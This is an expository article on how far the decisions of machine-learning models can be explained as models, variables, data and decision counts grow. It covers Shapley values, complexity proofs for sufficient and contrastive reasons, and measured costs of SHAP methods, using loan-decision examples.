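# Scalability and Interpretability: Whether Every Decision Can Still Be Explained as Models and Datasets Grow

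## What explaining every decision requires

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input into an output using numbers called parameters, which it learns from examples instead of having a programmer set them. A credit-scoring model, for example, takes an applicant's income and payment history and returns a score, and a language model takes a question and returns an answer. Each output is a decision, and an explanation of a decision is an account of why the model gave that output. Applicants want explanations to learn what to change, engineers want them to find faults, and in some fields the law requires institutions to provide them.

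Explaining every decision can be easy for a small model. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) notes that Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, reported in 2011 that it trained its credit models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a motive. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, and the formula can fit on a page. Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and many people believe that explanation becomes impossible somewhere between these two sizes.

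### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the belief is that enough complexity makes explanation impossible, regardless of the resources available. In the weak form, explanations remain possible, but each requires more resources or is less informative as the system grows.

Yampolskiy (2019) claims in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that for some decisions of an intelligent system, no explanation can be both fully accurate and comprehensible. Suppose a neural network, a model made of layers of simple connected units, approves or refuses a mortgage based on a hundred descriptors of the applicant. An explanation that included all hundred descriptors and all the network's weights would be of little use to anyone. An explanation that named only the two most influential descriptors would omit 98 others that also contributed, and the decision could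 have been different if it had been based on those two alone.

If missed payments and a high debt ratio are enough for a refusal whatever values the other 98 descriptors take, then naming those two is a short and exact explanation. Some refusals will have a short reason like that and others won't, and complexity proofs establish that finding out which can be very hard. Yampolskiy's more general argument treats explaining as lossless compression. No method can shorten every string of symbols, so some decisions will have no exact explanation shorter than the model and its data. But this guarantees only that incompressible strings exist, not that any particular loan decision is one of them. Yampolskiy aims the argument at superintelligent systems in unrestricted domains, and grants that narrow systems, such as a tic-tac-toe player, are explainable. So there would be a threshold between the two,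 but the argument doesn't locate it.

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that a model's prediction error plus the length of a completely faithful explanation cannot fall below the complexity of the task, apart from small corrections. They measure prediction error by the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure for text, and complexity by the average length of the shortest program that turns an input into the right output. If the task is complex and the model is good, the explanation has to be long, and past some length nobody can read it.

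That settles a version of the strong claim, but only for the model's behaviour as a whole. A completely faithful explanation, in Suzuki and Wang's sense, must let someone calculate the probability of every output for every input. A refused applicant needs far less, and Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

People who work on explanation methods more commonly make the weak claim. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of methods for language models, reports that many methods need heavy computation or repeated runs of the model, so explanations at the level of single words or layers often become impractical in real time at hundreds of billions of parameters. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand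 about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They call the obstacles open challenges, not fundamental barriers. In the experiments of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), however, all four measures of interpretability improved with scale across a thousandfold range of computation.

### Four kinds of growth

"Scale" can mean more variables (inputs such as income, or a word in a prompt), more parameters, more training data, or more decisions. These often grow together, but each creates different difficulties.

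As the number of variables grows, any method that tests what happens when some of them are missing has more combinations to try. The reader also has more to hold in mind, even when the mathematics is trivial. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, compare two linear regressions, formulas that multiply each variable by a fixed weight and add up the results. With five variables, "these five factors add up" is a decent explanation. With 10,000, the factors still add up and every weight can be inspected, but the reader learns almost nothing. Sorting the variables into meaningful groups, such as demographics or laboratory values, could make the explanation useful again, but automatically generated variables may not fall into such groups. Lipton had already argued that a linear model with enough variables can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

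As a model gains parameters, each evaluation (one run on one input) takes more computation. Methods that run the model many times therefore take more computation too, though parameter growth does not by itself increase the number of runs. Explaining what happens inside the model is harder still. Merry and colleagues consider a toy network with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output. Its 336 connections form about 10^101 possible subsets, any of which might be a part with its own function. That is too many for a blind search, though researchers have other ways to look for such parts. For models above 70 billion parameters, the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) lists further obstacles: many more patterns of interaction between layers, outputs that depend on components scattered across the network, and superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more internal features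 than they have neurons by overlapping them. The claim that superposition gets worse with size is also a hypothesis.

Still, a large model's individual decisions can have short explanations. Lipton gives the example of a decision tree, which sorts each case through a series of yes-or-no questions. A balanced tree with a million end points is unreadable as a whole, but each case passes through only 20 questions, which fit in a paragraph. Neural networks have no such obvious path, so whether their decisions can be explained depends heavily on what the explanation must show. Barez and colleagues consider methods that score each input's influence scalable, but these scores leave out how the model used the inputs.

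More training data most directly affects a different kind of explanation, training-data attribution, which estimates which training examples shaped an output, because every added example is another candidate. For an explanation in terms of variables, the amount of data may hardly matter. PREDICT, a heart-risk formula used by about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices, came from the records of 401,752 patients and has 12 variables and three interaction terms. Refitting the same formula to ten times as many patients would change its weights but not the number of terms.

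The total computation needed to explain every decision grows with the number of decisions, but the amount each person has to read does not, since each person reads the explanation of one decision. Merry and colleagues report that PREDICT has assessed more than 500,000 people. Its formula is so short that explaining one more result takes only a few multiplications. Where an explanation takes thousands of runs of a large model, the number of decisions may determine whether an institution explains all of them or only the contested ones.

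### What counts as an explanation

Suppose a linear credit score adds 2 points for every $1,000 of income. That weight is part of a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves over all its inputs. For an applicant who earns $40,000, income contributes 80 points. That contribution is part of a per-decision explanation, which the literature calls local. As Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, the 80 points depend on an unstated comparison with someone who earns nothing. If the comparison were with an average earner, the contribution would be smaller, or negative.

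The linear score is an inherently interpretable model, meaning that its computation is itself the explanation. For other models, people use post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model completely, it would equal the model and nobody would need the original. This objection is sound against a simple stand-in for the whole model, but it is weaker against an explanation of one refusal, which can be right about that applicant without covering anyone else.

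Her other objection also applies to single decisions. A model that predicts rearrest may use age and criminal history but not race. Since both correlate with race in the data, a second model could reproduce its predictions fairly well with a rule that a person "is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even though that is not why the first model made the prediction.

The rule lacks faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They hold that even a claim that a model is inherently interpretable must be tested like any other. They expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, and propose measuring faithfulness by degrees, perhaps for one kind of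 task or even one input at a time. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, such as deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions, and that their results can vary between tasks and models.

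### The Shapley value

SHAP, a family of post hoc methods, often comes up in arguments about how much computation explanations require. It applies the Shapley value, a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together, to a model by treating the variables as the players and the output as the earnings. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* traces the rule to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley.

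Suppose a loan model has two variables, income and credit history. For one applicant, income alone adds 10 points to a base score, credit history alone adds 20, and both together add 50. Twenty of those 50 points appear only when the model has both variables, so it is not obvious how to divide them. Shapley's method adds the variables one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score when it is added.

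| Order | Income adds | History adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then history | 10 | 40 |
| History first, then income | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

Income gets 20 points, history gets 30, and the credits add up to the full 50. For a set N of n variables, the credit of variable i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here S is any group of variables without i, and v(S) is the model's output, relative to the base score, when only that group is present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The rule is appealing because it is the only division that meets four conditions: the credits sum to the total, interchangeable variables get equal credit, a variable that never changes the output gets none, and when two games are added together, each variable's credit is the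 sum of its credits in the separate games.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) works through an example with real loan data. A model predicted default with a score of 1.00, compared with an average of 0.53 over the data set. The Shapley values divide the difference of 0.47 among the variables, and the borrower's current unpaid balance accounts for 0.36 of it.

Most models cannot run with a variable missing, so a method for computing Shapley values has to substitute something for it, and even an exact Shapley value depends on the substitute. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with zero replacing any missing variable. A man's gender gets a credit of zero if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, although the model and the man are the same.

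Computing the values exactly from the formula requires a model evaluation for every combination of variables, as *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states. Each variable is either present or absent, so n variables give 2^n combinations. Two variables give four, 20 give about a million, and 100 give about 10^30. A 100-word question to a language model has 100 variables if each word counts as one, and evaluating every combination would take some 40 trillion years at a billion evaluations a second. Exact computation takes this long when it makes no use of the model's internal structure. Chen and colleagues describe much faster methods that use the structure of linear models or trees, and sampling methods that estimate the values from a small share of the combinations.

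### Four tests

Whether every decision can be explained depends on whether anyone can compute the explanation, whether the institution can afford it for every decision, whether it is faithful to the model, and whether the person who receives it can understand it. Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee meeting the others.

With 20 variables, computing exact Shapley values for one disputed refusal takes about a million evaluations, which is manageable for a small credit model. Doing so for a million applicants takes about a trillion. A language model can write out reasons for its answer in a few more sentences, but *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that current training and evaluation favour reasons that sound right over reasons that are true of the model. The 10,000-variable regression has an exact explanation that takes almost no computation, but it doesn't help most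 readers.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, because highlighted content words would indicate a correct answer. But the highlights would never show how the model reached its answers. So an experiment in which explanations improve people's decisions is no evidence that the explanations are faithful.

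Researchers have given some of these questions more attention than others. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the automatic measures of explanation quality from 362 publications into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly measure faithfulness. Two measure coverage, which is whether a method yields an explanation for every case. Only one measures efficiency, using execution time, which 34 of the publications propose in some form. The review leaves out studies with human subjects, so its measures of brevity and plausibility are proxies for people's understanding.

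PREDICT comes close to passing all four tests. Merry and colleagues explained each of its 12 variables and how they combine, and their explanation follows the formula itself. But they wrote it for academics with experience of predictive models and checked it themselves. They did not try it on patients, who may want to know why their risk figure is high.

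## Proofs about how hard an exact explanation is to compute

Computing exact Shapley values for n variables takes 2^n model evaluations if the method ignores the model's structure. Complexity theory, which studies how much work a problem requires, can often settle whether a much faster method exists for a particular kind of model, if a few standard conjectures hold. Many of its results concern sufficient reasons and contrastive reasons, two kinds of explanation that are easier to state than Shapley values.

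### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of variables that fixes the decision whatever values the other variables take. A contrastive reason is a set of variables whose change can flip the decision. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give the formal definitions. Let f be the model, x the applicant's values, S a set of variables and S̄ all the other variables. S is a sufficient reason for the decision f(x) if

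$$f(x_S;\,z_{\bar S})=f(x)\quad\text{for every input } z,$$

where the bracket stands for an input that takes the variables in S from x and the rest from z. S is a contrastive reason if

$$f(z_S;\,x_{\bar S})\neq f(x)\quad\text{for some input } z.$$

Suppose a lender approves a loan if income is high and there is either no past default or a guarantor. An applicant with a high income, no past default and a guarantor gets the loan. Three variables form eight possible sets:

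| Variables in the set | Sufficient reason? | Contrastive reason? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Income | No | Yes, minimal |
| Default history | No | No |
| Guarantor | No | No |
| Income and default history | Yes, minimal | Yes |
| Income and guarantor | Yes, minimal | Yes |
| Default history and guarantor | No | Yes, minimal |
| All three | Yes | Yes |

A reason is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also a reason. This applicant has two minimal sufficient reasons: high income with a clean record, and high income with a guarantor. There are also two minimal contrastive reasons. The applicant would have been refused the loan with a low income, or with both a past default and no guarantor. A minimal reason need not be the smallest one, since one of these contrastive reasons has two variables and the other has one.

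A set of variables is sufficient exactly when the variables outside it are not contrastive, meaning that changing them cannot flip the decision. One altered application with a different outcome is enough to prove that a set is contrastive, but proving that a set is sufficient requires ruling out an exception among all the combinations of the other variables.

### Degrees of difficulty

A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input, which here includes the description of the model. Complexity theorists treat problems that such methods can solve as tractable. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The question "Can changing at most three variables flip this refusal?" is in NP for any model that runs quickly, because the altered application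 is the proof. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

The class Sigma-2-P consists of questions about whether some choice works in every case, such as "Is there a set of three variables that guarantees this refusal whatever values the others take?" Even after someone names the set, checking it may need another search. A Sigma-2-P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and probably harder than anything in NP. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") covers counting problems, such as how many possible applicants a model would approve. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) point out in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that a polynomial-time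 method for a #P-complete problem, one of the hardest in that class, would also imply P = NP.

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but some method may still solve most instances quickly.

### Trees, linear models and neural networks

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard it is to answer four questions about a single decision. They covered decision trees, linear classifiers (a weighted sum with a cut-off) and neural networks, all with yes-or-no variables. They call a problem "complete" for a complexity class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

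| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest contrastive reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Sigma-2-P-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| With some variables fixed, how many inputs does the model approve? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

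(coNP is the mirror image of NP, with quickly checkable proofs for "no" answers. A single exception proves that a set is not sufficient.)

Both kinds of reason are easy to compute for a linear classifier because its variables can be ranked by how much changing each one moves the score. To find the smallest contrastive reason for a refusal, one changes the variable that raises the score most, then the next, until the score crosses the cut-off. For a tree, a program works upwards from the end points and records at each question the fewest variables that must change to reach a different decision.

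The NP-hard entry for trees applies only to finding the smallest sufficient reason. The variables tested on an applicant's path through a tree always form a sufficient reason, so Lipton's tree with a million end points immediately gives one of at most 20 variables. Some of these variables may be unnecessary. A tree that tests past defaults before income will refuse a low earner with a clean record after two tests, even though the low income alone was enough. A program can remove the unnecessary variables one at a time and reach a minimal reason, from which no more can be removed, in polynomial time.

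Neural networks are harder because they can imitate logic. The loan rule fits into two units. Write each variable as 1 for high income, no default or a guarantor and as 0 otherwise, and let relu be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network

$$\mathrm{relu}\bigl(\text{income}-\mathrm{relu}(1-\text{no default}-\text{guarantor})\bigr)$$

then gives 1 for exactly the applicants whom the lender approves. Barceló and colleagues show that networks can copy any circuit of logical gates in this way. Questions about networks therefore include logical puzzles as special cases: if a network approves only inputs that solve a puzzle, finding a change that turns a refusal into an approval means solving the puzzle.

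All of these hardness proofs already apply to networks with a few layers, so the difficulty arises long before a network has billions of parameters. Barceló and colleagues had to use a finer theory and a further conjecture to find any effect of depth. If the conjecture holds, finding the smallest contrastive reason is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, provided that the weights have few digits.

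The #P-complete entry for linear classifiers also depends on how many digits the weights have. If the weights are whole numbers of moderate size, as in a scorecard that awards points, a program can add the variables one at a time and count how many combinations reach each total. With 100 variables and totals up to 1,000 points, that takes on the order of 100,000 additions. The problem is hard only when the weights can have so many digits that nearly every combination has a different total.

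### Exact Shapley values

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* when the 2^n evaluations can be avoided. If the variables are statistically independent, computing a model's Shapley values is as hard as computing its average output, apart from a polynomial factor. One direction is easy to prove, because the Shapley values sum to the difference between the applicant's output and the average, so anyone who has them can work out the average.

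The converse is harder to prove. The Shapley formula runs over every set of variables, but it gives sets of the same size the same weight, so it needs only one total for each size. Van den Broeck and colleagues recover these totals from the average output over a series of imaginary populations. From one population to the next, every variable becomes more likely to match the applicant's value. Each average gives one linear equation, and solving these equations together gives the totals. For 100 variables, each Shapley value takes about 200 averages instead of some 10^30 evaluations.

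This helps only if the averages are easy to compute. They are for linear regression and decision trees, but computing them is #P-hard for logistic regression, the method behind the FICO models in 2011, because the curve that turns the weighted sum into a probability is nonlinear. Exact Shapley values can therefore be intractable even for a short formula. A lender can avoid the problem by explaining the weighted sum, in points, because that part is linear.

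In real data, incomes and payment histories depend on each other, which makes the computation harder. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that it becomes intractable even for trivial models under naive Bayes, one of the simplest ways to describe dependent variables. It is also #P-hard when the distribution is just the rows of a dataset.

*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) identifies a large family of models whose SHAP scores are easy to compute when features are independent, namely logical circuits that are decomposable and deterministic. In a decomposable circuit, the parts joined by an "and" share no variables, so their probabilities multiply. In a deterministic one, the parts joined by an "or" are never true together, so their probabilities add. The loan rule is not deterministic, because an applicant can have both a clean record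 and a guarantor. Rewriting it as "high income, and either no default or a default with a guarantor" fixes this without changing any decision. Every decision tree, however large, has an equivalent circuit of this kind.

Without either condition, the problem is #P-hard. Arenas and colleagues also show that some approximations are hard for rules in the form of a list of alternatives, each a combination of conditions. Under widely believed conjectures, no polynomial-time method can reliably estimate Shapley values for these rules to within a chosen percentage, or reliably tell which of two variables has the larger value. Random sampling can meet the weaker requirement of an estimate within a fixed number of points, but it may put variables with nearly equal values in the wrong order.

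The choice of substitute for a missing variable affects both the SHAP values and how hard they are to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares three substitutes. For a missing income, baseline SHAP inserts one fixed reference income, interventional SHAP inserts the incomes of random people, and conditional SHAP inserts the incomes of people who share the applicant's known values. For decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles that add up numerical predictions, the baseline and interventional versions take polynomial time, even with many kinds of dependent data. The conditional version is NP-hard for the same models when the data are the rows of a dataset. Popular SHAP programs usually compute the interventional version, which is one of the two easier versions for these models.

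All three versions are hard to compute for tree ensembles that vote on a category, and even the baseline version is hard for neural networks. Marzouk and colleagues prove the neural network result using a weighted vote, in which a motion passes if its supporters' votes reach a quota. Deciding whether a given voter can never change the result is coNP-complete. A small neural network can compute the outcome of this vote, and the voter's Shapley value is above zero exactly when the voter can change the result. So for some networks, even finding out whether a variable has any influence is intractable.

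### Explaining the average decision

Sufficient reasons that allow no exceptions can include nearly every variable, so researchers also study a looser kind. A set of variables counts as a reason if fixing them keeps the decision the same with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, when the other variables vary as they do in the data. For a single decision, finding such a set is harder than finding one that allows no exceptions.

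Adding a variable to an explanation can make it worse. For example, the lender refuses an applicant with a high income, a past default and no guarantor. If all eight combinations of the three variables are equally common, the chance of refusal with no variables fixed is 62.5%, because the rule refuses five of the eight. Fixing income at high lowers the chance to 25%. Fixing default history as well raises it to 50%, and fixing all three raises it to 100%.

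Because of this, the obvious method can miss a smaller reason. It starts with all the variables and removes one at a time as long as the probability stays above the threshold, stopping when no single removal is possible. But removing two variables together might still have worked, because the second removal can raise the probability back above the threshold. Finding a minimal reason of this kind for one decision is NP-hard even for decision trees with independent variables.

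Bassan and colleagues prove that this problem does not arise in the global version, which averages the probability over all applicants. This average is the chance that two random people who share the chosen values get the same decision. In a group where the lender approves a share p, that chance is p² + (1 − p)². Splitting the group by another variable may lower the chance in one half, but it never lowers the average of the halves, because the curve of p² + (1 − p)² bends upwards. In the loan example, the average is 53% with no variables, 81% with income, 88% with income and default history, and 100% with all three.

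A quantity is monotone if it never falls as variables join the set. When the probability is monotone, removing variables one at a time finds a minimal global reason in polynomial time, because if no single removal keeps the probability above the threshold, no larger removal can. The method works for decision trees with independent variables and, if a fixed dataset supplies the distribution, for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks and tree ensembles. Finding a minimal reason for a single decision remains NP-hard for networks and tree ensembles even with such a dataset.

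Finding the smallest global reason requires a second property. When variables are independent, the global probability for sufficient reasons is supermodular, meaning that a variable contributes more when it joins a larger set. Default history adds about 3 percentage points on its own, 6 when the set already contains income, and 12.5 when it contains both income and guarantor. The corresponding probability for contrastive reasons, which measures how often changing the set flips the decision, is submodular, meaning that a variable contributes less as the set grows.

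A method that starts with no variables and repeatedly adds the one with the largest contribution works well when returns diminish, because the early additions contribute the most and the method adds few unnecessary variables. The contrastive reason it finds is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of rows in the dataset. The bound is looser for sufficient reasons, because a variable may contribute little until others have been added, but it is still constant for a fixed dataset. For a single decision of a network or tree ensemble, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any bound on how many times longer its explanation is than the shortest one, unless P = NP.

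So explaining a whole model on average can be easier than explaining one of its decisions. But the average explanation cannot replace the individual one. A refused applicant who learns that income and default history score 88% on average still does not know that a guarantor would have been enough. Explaining the whole model is also not always easier. For sufficient reasons without exceptions, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that the global task is harder than the per-decision one in linear models, but easier in decision trees and neural networks.

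### Hard small models and easy large ones

Credit models often combine several simple models into an ensemble. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that two linear classifiers are enough to make the smallest contrastive reason NP-hard to find, and five are enough to make the smallest sufficient reason Sigma-2-P-hard to find. The proof for two classifiers uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact target. Suppose one classifier approves totals of at least 10,000 points, the other approves totals of at most 10,000, and the lender requires both approvals. Only applicants with exactly 10,000 points get a loan, so finding a change that leads to approval means solving a subset-sum problem. A method that works for every pair of linear classifiers would have to handle this model, even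 though no lender would build it.

For a fixed number of decision trees, by contrast, a program can check a sufficient reason, find the smallest contrastive reason and compute Shapley values for independent variables in polynomial time. It does so by going through every combination of one end point per tree, since each combination determines the vote. Three trees with 100 end points each give a million combinations, but a hundred trees with eight end points each give about 10^90, so making the trees smaller doesn't help if there are many of them. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

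In an additive model, the score is a sum of separate curves, one for each variable. People usually consider such models interpretable because each curve can be plotted. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the difficulty of computing exact explanations for them depends on how the variables are recorded. If each variable takes a value from a short list, such as income in bands, a program can tabulate every curve and find the smallest sufficient and contrastive reasons in polynomial time, even when the curves are themselves neural networks. If income can be any number and the curves are neural networks or boosted trees, finding the smallest contrastive reason is NP-hard, because even finding the highest point of one curve may be intractable.

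Shapley values for a banded model can be computed in polynomial time when the output is the score, but computing them is #P-hard when the output is "approve" or "refuse", because the cut-off means the output is no longer a sum of the variables' contributions. With banded variables, rounding the weights to a few digits makes fast computation possible again. A lender could make some exact explanations practical to compute with small changes to the model, though banding and rounding may alter a few decisions.

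The most useful result for large models restricts the size of the explanation instead of the model. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, observe that for any model that runs in polynomial time, a program can find a contrastive reason of at most k variables by trying every set of up to k variables, which takes about n^k evaluations for n variables. With 100 yes-or-no variables, there are 5,050 ways to change one or two of them and about 167,000 ways to change up to three. The number of parameters affects how long each evaluation takes, but not how many are needed. If a language model is given a 100-word yes-or-no question, 5,050 runs would show whether deleting any one or two words changes its answer. If the shortest reason has ten words, the same search needs more than 10^13 runs.

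Ordyniak and colleagues prove, however, that finding a sufficient reason for the decision of a tree ensemble stays hard even when the reason has a small fixed size, because one must still check that no combination of values for the other variables changes the decision. They also find that a set of if-then rules can be harder to explain than a decision tree, even though each rule is easy to read. But all the explanation problems they study become tractable for large logical circuits if the wiring is close to tree-shaped and the circuit contains few majority votes.

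### From worst cases to actual models

None of these theorems gives a model size beyond which explanation fails. Two linear classifiers can already be hard to explain, while short contrastive reasons can be found for a network of any size in a predictable number of runs. Hardness also describes how computation grows with the number of variables, so it implies little about a model with few of them. A model with 12 yes-or-no variables has 4,096 possible inputs, and a program can try them all whatever the model is.

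The hard cases in the proofs are models built to encode puzzles, and a model trained on loan records may not resemble them. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation, and suggest looking for properties that better predict how hard a model is to explain in practice. The proofs don't show that trained models are easy to explain, either. Some researchers translate questions about tree ensembles into logic or optimisation problems and use general-purpose solvers on them. These solvers have no polynomial-time guarantee, so researchers have to measure how they perform on a particular model.

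In their survey of contrastive explanations, Artelt and colleagues report that finding the smallest change that flips a decision is computationally hard for ensembles and for most single models. Decision trees are exceptions, as are monotonic classifiers, in which raising a variable can push the decision in only one direction. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, even an approximately smallest change is hard to find. The programs people use generally return a change that flips the decision, without guaranteeing that it is the smallest. For example, a refused applicant might learn that a guarantor and a higher income would have secured the loan. Evaluating the model once confirms this, but a guarantor alone would have been enough.

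A claim of sufficiency is harder to confirm. If a lender uses a neural network and says that missed payments and a high debt ratio were enough for a refusal, checking every combination of the other 98 variables may be impossible. Checking a random sample takes little computation. If 3,000 random combinations produce no exception, the true rate of exceptions is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, however many variables or parameters the model has. But a rare exception can remain, and the disputed case may depend on it.

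## Measured costs of explaining a decision by its inputs

Programs use four methods to avoid running a model on all 2^n combinations of its n variables: estimating Shapley values from a sample of combinations, using the structure of the model, training a second model to predict the explanations, or searching for the few combinations that matter. Measured times range from a few microseconds to more than ten minutes per decision.

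### Sampling combinations

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), works with any model. It draws random sets of variables and runs the model on each set, with substitutes for the missing variables. It then fits a regression that gives every variable one credit, so that the credits of the variables in a set add up as closely as possible to the output for that set. In the notation of the Shapley formula, the regression minimises

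$$\sum_{S} w(S)\Bigl[v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2,\qquad w(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

on condition that all the credits together equal the full output. If the sum runs over every set, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. In the earlier loan example, the credits for income and credit history must total 50 and come as close as possible to the 10 and 20 points that each added alone. The solution is again 20 and 30.

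The weights w(S) are largest for very small and very large sets, where the effect of a single variable is easiest to see. With 100 variables, the one-variable sets together have about 25 times the total weight of the 50-variable sets. Each evaluation helps to estimate every variable's credit at once, so KernelSHAP needs fewer evaluations than older sampling methods that estimated each credit separately.

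In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed KernelSHAP on an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. One explanation took 23.4 seconds with 1,500 model evaluations and 3.3 seconds with 200. They combined the Shapley values for each answer into a score of how much the answer relied on the text rather than the image. The scores from 200 evaluations had a correlation above 0.99 with those from 1,500, so the extra evaluations added little for this purpose.

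Newer estimators choose more carefully which sets to evaluate. Many evaluate each set together with its complement, because Shapley values depend only on the difference between the two outputs. ShapleyOG also fits a statistical model to the outputs so far and picks the next pair that should most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, compared it with six other estimators on 15 tasks with 13 to 111 variables, using up to 8,192 evaluations per decision. One task used credit data with 20 variables, for which 8,192 evaluations cover less than 1% of the combinations.

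ShapleyOG had the lowest average error against exact Shapley values at every budget from 256 evaluations upwards. It sometimes matched the strongest competitor, OddSHAP, with about half as many evaluations. But ShapleyOG also takes time to choose which sets of inputs to evaluate, about a minute per decision at 2,048 evaluations and 15 minutes at 8,192 for the larger tasks. It was the better choice when one evaluation took 0.1 seconds or more. With a faster model, at 0.01 seconds per evaluation, OddSHAP reached the same accuracy sooner.

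### Using the structure of trees

TreeSHAP, as described in *GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2020), computes Shapley values for ensembles of decision trees without sampling. In each tree a case reaches one leaf and receives its value, so the output is a sum over leaves, and TreeSHAP can calculate each variable's credit one path at a time and add up the results. When a variable on the path is missing, the case goes down both branches in the same proportions as the training examples did. Variables that are not on a path have no effect on it. For variables on the path, TreeSHAP keeps one running total for each size of set instead of listing every set of variables.

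The running time is proportional to T × L × D², for T trees with L end points each and a maximum depth of D. For 100 trees with 64 end points and a depth of six, that is about 230,000 steps. The number of variables does not appear in the formula.

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, timed TreeSHAP and a faster version of their own on an ordinary processor. These are their results for the largest ensemble they trained on each dataset:

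| Data | Variables | Trees | End points per tree | TreeSHAP, seconds per 1,000 decisions | Quadrature-TreeSHAP, seconds per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 54 | 8,000 | 2.4 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Census income | 14 | 1,000 | 613 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| House prices | 8 | 1,000 | 3,703 | 29.0 | 7.7 |
| Images of clothing | 784 | 10,000 | 296 | 51.8 | 5.6 |

TreeSHAP took 160 times as long on the house-price model as on the forest-cover model, although the house-price model has 8 variables and the forest-cover model has 54. The house-price model has almost 200 times as many end points in total. Here the size of the model determines the running time, and the number of variables hardly matters. The slowest explanation still took only about 50 milliseconds.

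Quadrature-TreeSHAP calculates a variable's Shapley value by computing its average effect when every other variable is present with probability p, then averaging over all values of p from 0 to 1. Because the effect is a polynomial in p, a weighted average over eight well-chosen values was enough to reach machine precision. TreeSHAP is exact in theory, but in trees deeper than 32 levels its rounding errors grew until the credits no longer added up to the output. Quadrature-TreeSHAP avoids this problem. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), which uses a similar calculation, reports that results from eight values of p differed from the exact version by at most 4 × 10^−14.

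Graphics processors make explaining large batches of decisions much faster. For a model with 100 trees and 8 variables, Mitchell and colleagues explained about 7,000 decisions a second on 40 processor cores and 1.2 million a second on eight graphics processors. For batches of fewer than about 180 decisions, the processor cores were faster than a single graphics processor, because starting a job on a graphics processor takes time.

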